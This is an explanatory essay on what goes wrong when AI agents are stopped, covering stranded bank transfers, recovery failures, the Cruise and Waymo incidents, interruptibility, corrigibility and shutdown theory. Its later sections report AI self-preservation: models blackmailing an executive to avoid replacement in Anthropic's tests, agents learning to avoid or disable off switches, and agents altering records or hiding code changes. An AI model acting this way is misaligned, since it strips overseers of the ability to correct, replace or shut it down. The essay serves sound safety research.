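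The operator may not find out that a stop has failed. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes a command that ran to completion after the software had reported it as aborted. In another case, a killed run left behind a lock, which tells other programs to keep away from a file or record while one of them is changing it. A lock left this way can block every other program until somebody removes it. Joshi also checked a self-built harness, the program around a language model that turns its replies into actions, against 30 requirements. It failed 14, including the requirement that a stop take effect everywhere.

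Temporary permissions cause the opposite problem. An agent might open a company's firewall to move some data and plan to close it afterwards. If the agent is stopped before then, the firewall stays open.

Other agents may also act on outdated messages. Suppose a sales agent tells a shipping agent that a customer has paid, then discovers that the payment failed. If an operator stops the sales agent before it can send a correction, the shipping agent still sends the goods. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) therefore recommends tracking all the work an agent has started or handed to others, and having a safe way to resume if the stop turns out to be unnecessary.

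Physical equipment may keep following its last command after an agent is stopped. If an agent switches on a heater, intending to switch it off at 80°C, and is stopped at 60°C, the heater stays on. A timer could turn the heater off when commands cease, but the same timer on a cooling pump might cause overheating, so designers have to choose how each machine should respond when commands cease.

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, points out that interrupting an agent never undoes what it has already done outside its own environment. It argues that whether an agent has reached the "safe state" required by the EU's AI Act depends on which part of the system people stopped and what they preserved.

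### A batch of bank transfers

Suppose an agent at a bank has to make 1,000 transfers of €500. Each is a debit from the payer's account, followed two seconds later by a credit to the recipient's. The agent starts 20 transfers a second. An operator stops it after 32 seconds, when it has made 640 debits and 600 credits. That leaves 40 transfers half done, with €20,000 taken from the payers but not credited to the recipients.

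For most of the run, about €20,000 was between accounts in this way. This did no harm because each payment arrived two seconds later. Now the 40 payments are stuck until someone finds them and either completes or refunds them.

Whether the stop was worthwhile depends on the reason for it. If the agent was paying the wrong people, the stop held back 360 transfers worth €180,000. In that case, it is also fortunate that the money in the half-done transfers has not yet reached the wrong accounts. If the agent was working properly, the stop was a false trip and brought no benefit.

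Restarting can do more damage than stopping. If the agent does not know how far it got, each obvious starting point produces a different error:

| Restart from | Payers debited twice | Recipients paid twice | Recipients never paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer 1 | 640 (€320,000) | 600 (€300,000) | 0 |
| Transfer 601 | 40 (€20,000) | 0 | 0 |
| Transfer 641 | 0 | 0 | 40 (€20,000) |

Restarting from the beginning repeats debits worth €320,000, more than the €180,000 that the stop held back. The correct procedure is to make the 40 missing credits and then continue from transfer 641. This requires separate records of debits and credits. An operator can avoid the repeated debits, but if a careless restart is likely, the harm it would cause counts toward the expected harm of stopping.

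### Stopping at once, finishing or undoing

The operator could have stopped the batch in other ways. If refunds run at the same speed as transfers, the options compare as follows:

| Method | Extra time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | None | 600 transfers complete, 40 half done |
| Finish transfers already under way | 2 seconds | 640 complete |
| Refund the half-done transfers | 2 seconds | 600 complete, 40 cancelled |
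| Reverse everything | At least 32 seconds | None complete, if every recipient still has the money |

Two seconds is very little compared with the time people need to decide. OpenAI, for example, allows its staff half an hour to dismiss an alarm, while this whole batch would take 52 seconds. Finishing the current step is a worse choice if the step lasts for hours or is itself the danger, such as deleting a customer database.

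Engineers can also design the task so that an abrupt stop does less damage. An atomic transaction makes a group of changes take effect together or not at all. If an agent is moving money between two accounts in one database, the database can treat each debit and its matching credit as a single transaction and discard any that are unfinished when the agent stops. However, the database locks both accounts during each transfer, so other programs have to wait even if nobody stops the agent. Two banks can coordinate such a transaction through a program that tells both when to commit. If that program stops after both banks have agreed to commit but before it tells them to, both may have to keep their accounts locked.

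A saga avoids long locks by dividing a long job into small steps, each with a compensating action that reverses its effect, such as a refund for a debit. If the job fails, the compensating actions run in reverse order. *POLAR* (2026) traces the idea to a 1987 paper by Garcia-Molina and Salem and describes two recent versions for AI agents. SagaLLM writes the compensating actions while it plans the task, and STRATUS assigns the undoing to a separate agent. A separate agent is useful when an operator stops the first one, because a halted agent can't undo its own steps. If the operator has also revoked the halted agent's credentials, restarting it won't help, and someone else needs the access and records to run the compensating actions.

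Compensation does not always restore the original situation. *NaSh* (2025), a proposal for a safer command line run by a language model, notes that some services allow an action to be undone only for a limited time, some undo it but keep the payment, and some do not allow it to be undone at all. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs each tool call and looks for a matching action to reverse it. If it finds none, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is risky because some of the most serious actions cannot be reversed.

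Another approach is to delay actions that are hard to reverse. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) lets an agent make reversible changes in a private copy and queues its outward actions until the system has checked the whole task. A stop before that point would leave all 1,000 payers untouched. However, every payment has to wait until the last one is ready, and the method is awkward for tasks in which the agent needs a real reply from outside before it can plan its next step. A stop while the queue is emptying could still leave transfers half done.

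With idempotent calls, every operation carries an identifier, and a service that receives the same identifier twice returns its earlier answer without acting again. After a restart, the agent could begin again from transfer 1, and the bank would not repeat the 640 debits and 600 credits it had already made. This adds almost no delay to the stop, but it only works if the repeated call carries the same identifier as the original.

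### How often recovery goes wrong

AI agents are bad at reusing identifiers, and they often do harm when they try to recover from a failure. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studied 13,988 recorded runs in AppWorld, a test environment of simulated shopping, mail and payment apps. It found 1,897 cases in which an agent's code failed after requesting at least one change. In 71 per cent of these, the agent rewrote the code and requested the same changes again.

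They then replayed a random sample of 200 cases and compared the databases before and after. Of the 143 half-finished cases they could judge, 30 led to a harmful recovery. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimated the rate at 24.6 per cent, with a range of 15.6 to 34.4. Twenty of the 30 repeated an action, such as placing an order. Four destroyed existing data, and six introduced a new mistake, such as buying the wrong product. In all 30, the damage remained at the end of the run.

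These figures may overstate the problem for current agents. Most of the cases came from models released before 2025 or from one small open model. Only five of the cases that could be judged came from other recent models, and one of those was harmful. Some of the wrong purchases may also have been ordinary planning errors unrelated to the failure.

In a pilot of 17 cases, Trofimov and Novikov also asked a model to label its own operations. Six recoveries caused harm without labels, five when the system enforced labels, and seven when it also rejected every unlabelled change. The model often gave a repeated operation a new label, so the system did not detect the repeat. Identifying operations by their content would have caught every harmful change in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries, but it would also have matched changes that the task required in 30 cases. A bank using this method might refuse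 a second €500 payment from the same payer to the same recipient, even if the payer intended both.

This suggests that the software running the agent should assign the identifiers and keep the records. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested such a system by interrupting tool calls. In 200 crashes followed by a replay, the full system never repeated an action, while at least two simpler versions each did so 117 times. When Xu switched off reconciliation, the step that checks with the outside service what happened, the system still made no duplicates. However, in all 100 cases where the crash came after an action had taken effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened. At the bank, blocking duplicates would prevent the €320,000 of repeated debits, but finding the missing €20,000 would require reconciliation.

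There is much less evidence that deliberately stopping an agent causes harm. Xu constructed the test cases, and the failures in AppWorld came from faulty code. Neither study measured how often an operator's stop hurts anyone in a live system. They show that half-finished work is a weakness of agents, and stopping an agent is one of several ways to cause it.

### Interrupting a model while it reasons

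A stop can also come while a model is still working out what to do. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, using maths and programming problems and mainly the open models Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2. They let each model solve a problem once, then replayed its reasoning and interrupted it at points from 10 to 90 per cent of the way through.

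| Interruption | Main failure | Largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer now | The model goes on reasoning inside its answer | Answers ten times as long |
| Work faster | The model abandons its reasoning almost at once | Accuracy falls by up to 30 per cent |
| A correction to the problem | The model doubts the correction and carries on as before | Accuracy falls by up to 60 per cent |

When ordered to answer immediately, the models usually gave better answers the later the order came. But many kept reasoning after being told to stop, and some programming answers included the rest of the reasoning as code comments. For corrections, adding a sentence in the model's own voice to confirm that the update was genuine solved the problem on two easier sets of maths questions, but only partly on harder tasks.

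None of these models was using tools, so a bad response to an interruption produced only a wrong or long answer. For an agent, the results are a reason not to rely on a message asking it to finish quickly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends stop mechanisms that work outside the agent's reasoning. It also makes whoever controls the agent's environment responsible for halting the agent and, when necessary, reversing its effects.

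In a later experiment, reported in *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave six models 165 tasks that involved changing working copies of websites, including a shop and a forum. About 60 per cent of the way through, the user added a requirement, corrected a mistake or withdrew a detail. When the user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 55 per cent of the tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral Large 3 completed 23 per cent.

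Those low scores partly reflect the difficulty of the tasks. A better measure of harm is how often the interruption spoiled a run that would otherwise have succeeded. When the user added a requirement, each model had 14 to 22 such runs, and the interruption spoiled one to five of them. Some of those failures could be chance, since a model may do a task differently on a second attempt. The experiment also tested only changes of instruction, not commands to halt and leave things in order.

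### The Cruise collision

The best-documented harm from an automated stopping procedure involves a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the next nine seconds from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned.

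| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The taxi hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h, having only just begun to brake |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts moving again to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect while it is still moving |
| 5.8 | It detects that a wheel is slipping and begins to slow down |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 6 metres |

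The taxi moved again to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the chance of a further crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, this is not necessarily the least risky option. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on the type of collision. It misclassified this one as a side impact, so the car pulled over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that the engineering consultancy Exponent also found that the car failed to detect where the woman was and misidentified its own position.

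This was strictly a transient hazard. The car had already stopped, and its attempt to pull over added several seconds of serious harm. Koopman has no doubt that the dragging made her injuries much worse, although the first two impacts had already hurt her. Pulling over is sensible after many minor collisions, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another, but it was dangerous in this situation, which the software failed to recognise.

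Koopman suggests that public criticism of Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged the company to make them move quickly. He recommends that a car wait briefly for a remote assistant after a collision. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars and said the new version would have kept the car still. It estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, closed its investigation in January 2025. Its *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that Cruise had ceased operating by then.

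### Waymo's taxis in the San Francisco blackout

Waiting for a remote assistant can also cause harm if many cars do it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go, then wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It describes the requests as a precaution from the company's early days and says they created a backlog when too many arrived together.

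Waymo (2026) told the state's transport regulator that 829 of its cars had been in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of which had other causes, such as heavy traffic. After over 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the remaining cars, at least 63 by the count of SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. SFCTA also stated that over 1,500 taxis stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars.

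The effects on emergency services were more serious than one would expect from those percentages. According to the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, most of it on hold. The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, but it could not fully separate the cars' effects from those of the blackout.

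Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, observed that some of the stranded taxis were blocking each other. An operator might have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent. Making each car wait when its software was uncertain was reasonable for one car at one junction. The rule failed because the same event caused uncertainty in many cars at once, and they all depended on the same small group of people.

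The evidence does not support the idea that Waymo caused a second transient hazard by suspending its service at 5:55 p.m., even though the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m. All three cases involving emergency services began before the suspension, and the backlog of requests had been growing since about 5 p.m. People may also have reported cars that had been stuck for some time. Waymo has declined to disclose how long its cars obstructed traffic, information that would help settle the question.

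The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the state's tightened rules require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Companies must also direct their cars to leave an emergency area within two minutes of an official order, so a car that can only stop would not comply.

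Despite the blackout, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved a Waymo expansion in August 2026, after staff had asked for more information about passenger safety during disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had warned that stalled taxis could block its trolley tracks, but the staff ruled this objection outside the scope of their review.

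### Why "do nothing" is a poor default

Cruise's car should have stayed where it was, but doing that caused harm with some of Waymo's cars. "Do nothing" is a safe instruction only if the present situation can safely continue, which is often not the case for a system already in motion. If a car on a bend does nothing, its steering wheel stays turned, and the car may leave the road when the bend ends.

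Research on AI side effects has run into a formal version of this problem. One way to discourage an agent from making unnecessary changes is to subtract a penalty from its reward:

r′ = r − λ d(s, b)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has produced, and b is a baseline state. The function d measures the difference between s and b, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts. A natural choice for b is the inaction baseline, the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. But the result depends on when the inaction is assumed to begin.

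In the bank example, if b is the world in which the agent never started, the penalty is smallest when the agent reverses everything. That would recover the 40 stranded payments but also cancel 600 that customers wanted, a problem researchers call offsetting. If b is the world in which the agent does nothing from now on, the €20,000 stays stranded, and completing the 40 transfers counts as a side effect. In the bend example, the same baseline treats leaving the road as normal and penalises steering. Such a penalty can still be useful, but someone has to decide which unfinished actions the agent should complete.

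For many tasks, designers can make that decision in advance by marking the points at which the agent can safely be stopped, such as after each credit. A stop order would then give the agent a fixed time to reach the next such point and cut it off if it did not. The bank could allow five seconds, enough to complete all 40 transfers in normal conditions. If the agent ignored the order and kept starting 20 new transfers a second, the bank could lose up to another €50,000 in that time.

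## How an AI system may act when it expects to be stopped

Giving an agent five seconds to reach a safe stopping point also tells it that a stop is coming. Unlike a reactor core, an agent that can plan may change its behaviour in response, so a warning can raise the hazard before the stop begins. The definition of a transient hazard still applies if time is measured from when the agent learns of the stop and C(t) describes what it would have done otherwise.

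An agent that expects to be stopped could respond badly in several ways. If earlier interruptions reduced its reward, it may have learned during training to avoid the situations that led to them. If it knows when it will be stopped, it may rush through risky steps to finish first. And if being replaced would prevent it from reaching a goal, it may act against the people who plan to replace it.

### Learning to avoid interrupts

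Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside in the rain, a person switches it off and takes it inside, so it earns nothing. Going out for a box therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, so a robot that learns from its rewards will stay indoors. Each interruption was sensible, but the robot learned from them to neglect the more important job. A robot with more options might learn to disable the switch.

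This harm appears in later runs, so a single interrupt doesn't create a transient hazard by itself. But a robot that has learned to recognise the signs of a coming interrupt could act on them, for instance by moving out of the operator's reach.

Orseau and Armstrong treat an interrupt as a temporary takeover, in which a safe routine chooses the agent's actions. Whether the agent learns to avoid takeovers then depends on how it learns. They compare two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, which both estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After each step, both methods move the old estimate part of the way towards a target:

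Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Here r is the reward, s′ is the next state and γ is the weight given to future rewards. Q-learning computes its estimates as if the agent will take the best available action next, even when an operator forces a different one. Sarsa uses the forced action, so interruptions lower its estimates.

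Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning, even when repeatedly interrupted, eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if it were never interrupted again, but Sarsa does not. In their counterexample, one course of action is worth 2 without interrupts but at most 1.75 if interrupts happen at least half the time. Another course, which never leads to an interrupt, is worth 1.8, so Sarsa learns to prefer it. A small change to Sarsa fixes this by updating its estimates with the action the agent would have chosen for itself.

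The proofs assume a finite number of states and an agent that tries every action in every state infinitely often. To keep exploring, the agent must ignore some stop commands. In one schedule that satisfies the proof, the share it ignores after t steps is c/ln t, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, the agent would still ignore about 7 per cent of commands after a million steps. Repeating the command would usually work, but this is an awkward property for an emergency stop. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which include common ways of training language models.

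A safely interruptible agent acts as if it will never be interrupted again, so it has no reason to resist an interruption, but it doesn't prepare for one. If an operator announces a stop in advance, the agent should also limit the damage the stop does to its current tasks. Orseau and Armstrong thought announced stops might need a completely different solution.

### Hurrying before a deadline

An agent that prepares for a stop may do so badly. In an invented example, an agent has to move 20 databases to a new server. Each move takes one minute, and checking it takes two more. One in ten unchecked moves damages the data, compared with one in a hundred checked moves.

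| Notice | With checks | Without checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 6 moves, 0.06 expected errors | 20 moves, 2 expected errors |
| 60 minutes | 20 moves, 0.2 expected errors | 20 moves, 2 expected errors |

Suppose the agent gains one point for each move and loses c points for each error. With 20 minutes' notice, its expected score is 6 − 0.06c if it checks its work and 20 − 2c if it doesn't. Skipping the checks scores higher unless the penalty for an error is more than about seven points. With an hour's notice, the agent can check everything and still finish, so any penalty makes checking the better choice. With less than a minute's notice, it can't complete a move, so it gains nothing by hurrying.

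There is little direct evidence of such behaviour. Wu and colleagues told models to work faster, but the models had no tools, so rushing could do no damage. In the database example, ordering the agent to start nothing new after the warning would remove the incentive, if the agent obeyed.

### Designing an agent that accepts correction

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) defines a corrigible agent as one that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. The paper studies agents that choose the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number representing how much the agent values an outcome. The difficulty is combining a utility function for normal work, U_N, with another, U_S, that rewards shutting down after somebody presses a button.

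If normal work is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 4, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 15, it gains by getting them to press it, and the easiest way might be to do something alarming. A method called utility indifference tries to avoid both problems by adding a correction to the value of shutting down:

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

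Here a is the action the agent takes before anyone decides whether to press the button, and E is the expected value. The correction makes the agent expect the same utility whether or not someone presses the button. The agent shuts down when someone presses it, and gives up no utility to make a press more or less likely.

Soares and colleagues found two serious faults in this method. One is that the agent will give up nothing to keep its shutdown working. If it writes control software for heavy machinery, for example, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make the machines obey a stop command.

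The agent can also gain by arranging to be shut down after bad news. Suppose a coin toss gives it 10 units of utility for heads and none for tails. If it only watches, it expects 5. If it builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands on tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so the agent expects 10. The formula scores the agent as if it had avoided tails, although the device has no effect on the coin.

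Even deciding what a shutdown should involve is difficult. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent that has started constructing a building. Dropping control of its machinery at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the unfinished work could keep parts of the agent running for days. They concluded that no solution yet met all their requirements.

### The off-switch game

Another approach is to make the agent unsure of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human without knowing exactly what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose its plan and let the human decide. For example, the plan might be worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the human knows which.

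| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Let the human decide | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot does at least as well by deferring to a rational human as by carrying out its plan without asking or switching itself off, because such a human stops the plan only when it would do harm. Deferring is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could either help or do harm.

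The advantage of deferring shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which beats acting only if e is below 0.4. More generally, if the plan is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, the robot should defer only if e is below 1 − p, meaning that the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. A robot 99 per cent sure of its plan would override a human who errs 2 per cent of the time, and a completely certain robot would override anyone who ever errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise found that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human leaves its off switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

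Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty reduced the value the robot produced, and that the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

They also assumed that the robot could learn about the human's wishes only from the human's decision. With another source of information, it might disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, examined a robot that knows things the human doesn't. They found that under the best strategy, the robot sometimes avoids shutdown even if the human is perfectly rational. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less. This matters for replacement, because an agent that has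 done a job for months may well know things the person replacing it does not.

Soares and colleagues had raised a more basic objection to relying on uncertainty, which is that the agent's way of working out what people want may itself be mistaken. An agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction could be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

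### Agents with no preference about when they stop

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, has tried to show more generally why shutdown is difficult. The three theorems in Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, can be put roughly as follows:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it.
- An agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
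- A patient agent will accept costs now to influence a shutdown later, and the more patient it is, the more it will pay.

An agent's patience can greatly affect how much it would give up now to avoid a later shutdown. Suppose avoiding a shutdown 50 steps away would be worth 100 units to the agent at that time. The agent would give up only about half a unit now if each step of delay reduces the value of a benefit by 10 per cent, but about 95 units if each step reduces it by 0.1 per cent.

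*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent tries to do well in the time it has but does not prefer to have more. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested this in small grid worlds, where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. Agents received less reward for repeatedly choosing the same run length, which taught them to vary their choice. On unfamiliar grids, they scored about 0.75 for both usefulness and neutrality about run length. A language model trained on written versions of the task scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

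Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this neutrality can make an agent give up a lot of value. One of Cullen and colleagues' grids offers a coin worth 2 in a short run or a coin worth 4 in a longer one. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 3, although it could get 4 every time. It still gets the maximum score for usefulness, because Cullen and colleagues compare each run only with others of the same length. They chose this measure because an agent that always prefers longer runs may resist shutdown. But Thorstad points out that the loss has no upper limit if longer runs become more and more valuable.

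Neutrality also wouldn't prevent hurrying. A neutral agent that knows it has 20 minutes left will still try to achieve as much as it can in that time.

Thorstad also thinks the theory leaves out what an agent can learn from a request to stop, which is evidence that carrying on may do harm. An agent that cares about people's wishes should take that into account. Some models have interfered with a shutdown in experiments, but Thorstad cites a follow-up by Google DeepMind researchers in which clearer instructions, or an explanation of the reason for the shutdown, eliminated this behaviour. If this holds more widely, a warning that explains the stop should be safer than one that doesn't.

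### The replacement-threat experiments

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested how 16 models from several companies would respond to learning that they would be replaced. Each model played an email agent at a fictional company and could send messages without human approval. The model learned from the emails that the company would replace it later that day, and that the executive in charge was having an affair. In the main version, the model also had instructions to serve American interests, while its replacement would have the opposite goals. Anthropic ran the scenario 100 times per model and counted how often the model tried to blackmail the executive.

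| Model | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |
| Claude Opus 3 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% |

These rates come from tests that combined a threat of replacement with a conflict over goals, so they don't measure the effect of the threat alone. In versions that separated the two, either could lead to harmful behaviour by itself, and no model misbehaved when neither was present. This comparison is better evidence than the headline rates are that news of a replacement can itself raise the hazard.

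Anthropic acknowledged that the scenarios were contrived. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change the executive's mind, that the chief executive and board were out of reach, and that any successor would take the same view. Anthropic emphasised that the tests had limited the models' choices (Fortune, 2025). Models generally preferred ethical methods when they had any, and Anthropic knew of no such misconduct in real use. The rates therefore can't predict how often a real replacement would lead to blackmail, but they show that safety training at the time did not reliably prevent it.

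The models may also have been acting out a scenario that was obviously fictional. However, when Anthropic asked Claude to judge whether it was in a test, Claude misbehaved more often in the runs where it stated that the situation was real. This is only suggestive evidence against the role-play explanation, because a model's stated belief may not determine its behaviour.

### How later training changed the results

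In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the blackmail mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats in which the model had no tools. They think Claude treated the email scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story might. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This explanation partly supports the complaint that the scenarios were artificial, but an agent could also encounter a real dispute that reads like fiction.

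They then trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each took harmful actions, including blackmail, across three tests. Training on examples of an AI behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

Examples of Claude advising users who faced ethical dilemmas looked much less like the tests, but they matched the best result from similar scenarios with about one twenty-eighth as much text. They also produced better behaviour in a broader assessment. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent by using stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave.

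A low blackmail rate is less reassuring if the developer trained the model on similar scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had that training and almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. In a 2026 follow-up, Anthropic described new failures in simulated workplaces, such as agents altering records or hiding a code change. Those failures don't show resistance to replacement, but they are a reason not to assume the blackmail test covers everything an agent might do when it expects to be stopped.

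### Changing how a model retires

Developers can also change what happens to a model when it is replaced. In November 2025 Anthropic published commitments on retiring its models. It listed models acting to avoid shutdown as a safety risk of retirement, and also noted the loss to users attached to a particular model. It promised to keep the weights (the numbers that define a trained model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences about future models, but did not commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was broadly neutral about its own retirement and asked for more support for users who valued particular models.

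In terms of Thornley's theorems, a promise to keep an agent's weights should weaken its preference against shutdown, because retirement no longer has to be permanent. But the promise helps only if the agent knows about it, believes it, and is concerned with its own survival. A model told to serve American interests would still fail at that task while its weights were in storage, so it might matter more to that model whether its replacement will continue the work.

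The burden of the commitments is small compared with the harm they might prevent, so even a small effect could make them worthwhile. They can't replace training or limits on what an agent can do, because a developer may need to shut down a model that has no reason to welcome the shutdown.

### Short notice and long notice

Stopping an agent without notice gives it no chance to hurry or resist, but leaves its work half done. A few seconds' notice is enough to finish a bank transfer and leaves little time for anything else. Minutes or hours of notice may be more dangerous, because the agent has time to act but perhaps not enough to finish its work carefully or settle a disagreement. In Anthropic's first demonstration of the blackmail scenario, Claude Sonnet 3.6 had seven minutes left before shutdown. It considered suggesting a discussion with the executive, but noted the lack of time as a drawback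 and chose blackmail.

Weeks of notice before a shutdown would allow time for checks, a handover and objections through ordinary channels. They would also give a patient agent more time to influence the decision, and Thornley's third theorem suggests that it might make real sacrifices to do so. Anthropic's blackmail tests can't show which effect is stronger. The tests involved an imminent threat, and models might also act early against a more distant one, according to a passage from Anthropic's report reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026).

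Keeping the stop secret from the agent is unreliable, because people have to plan a replacement and the agent may read their messages. The models in Anthropic's scenarios found out this way, while they still had full access to the company's email. It is safer to first limit the agent to the permissions it needs to finish its work, and then tell it about the stop. At the bank, the agent could then make the 40 missing credits but no new debits.

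## Withdrawing an AI service or cutting its power

Even if an agent finishes its transfers, gives up its permissions and stops without resisting, its shutdown may cause problems for people who relied on it, because they still need the service. Until a fallback (the person, procedure or other system that takes over) is working, the task goes undone or people do it badly.

### Why the first hours may be the worst

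Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to sort 100 test results an hour by urgency, then finds that the system has been missing some dangerous ones. The hospital withdraws it, and staff sort the results by hand. Staff who practise regularly can sort 80 in the first hour, 100 in the second and 120 an hour after that. Staff who are out of practice sort 40 in the first hour and 20 more each hour until they reach 120.

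| End of hour | Backlog with practised staff | Backlog with unpractised staff |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 3 | 0 | 120 |
| 4 | 0 | 120 |
| 6 | 0 | 80 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The unpractised staff start at half the speed, but their backlog, added up hour by hour, amounts to more than 17 times as much waiting. Any result in the backlog could be urgent. The staff's shortfall is largest in the first hour, but the backlog peaks in the third and fourth, so a manager who checked after an hour would underestimate the problem.

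This is a transient hazard if the hand-sorting eventually catches enough of the results that the AI was missing.

As an AI system becomes more reliable, staff tend to do less of the work themselves, and new staff may never have done it. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues found signs of a resulting loss of skill at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before its introduction to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. If the loss of skill is real, a hospital that withdrew the AI would do worse for a time than one that had never used it.

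### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT without warning. Some users had built their work around GPT-4o, and others had become emotionally attached to it. After they protested, OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. The company retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it on a given day. With hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users, that could still be several hundred thousand people.

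GPT-5 was an immediate fallback for most tasks, such as drafting an email or explaining a spreadsheet, but it could not so easily replace a model that someone treated as a companion. The protests are evidence that some users were distressed, but they can't be used to estimate how many or for how long, because the most upset users were the most likely to post. There seems to be no published measurement of users' health or work after either withdrawal.

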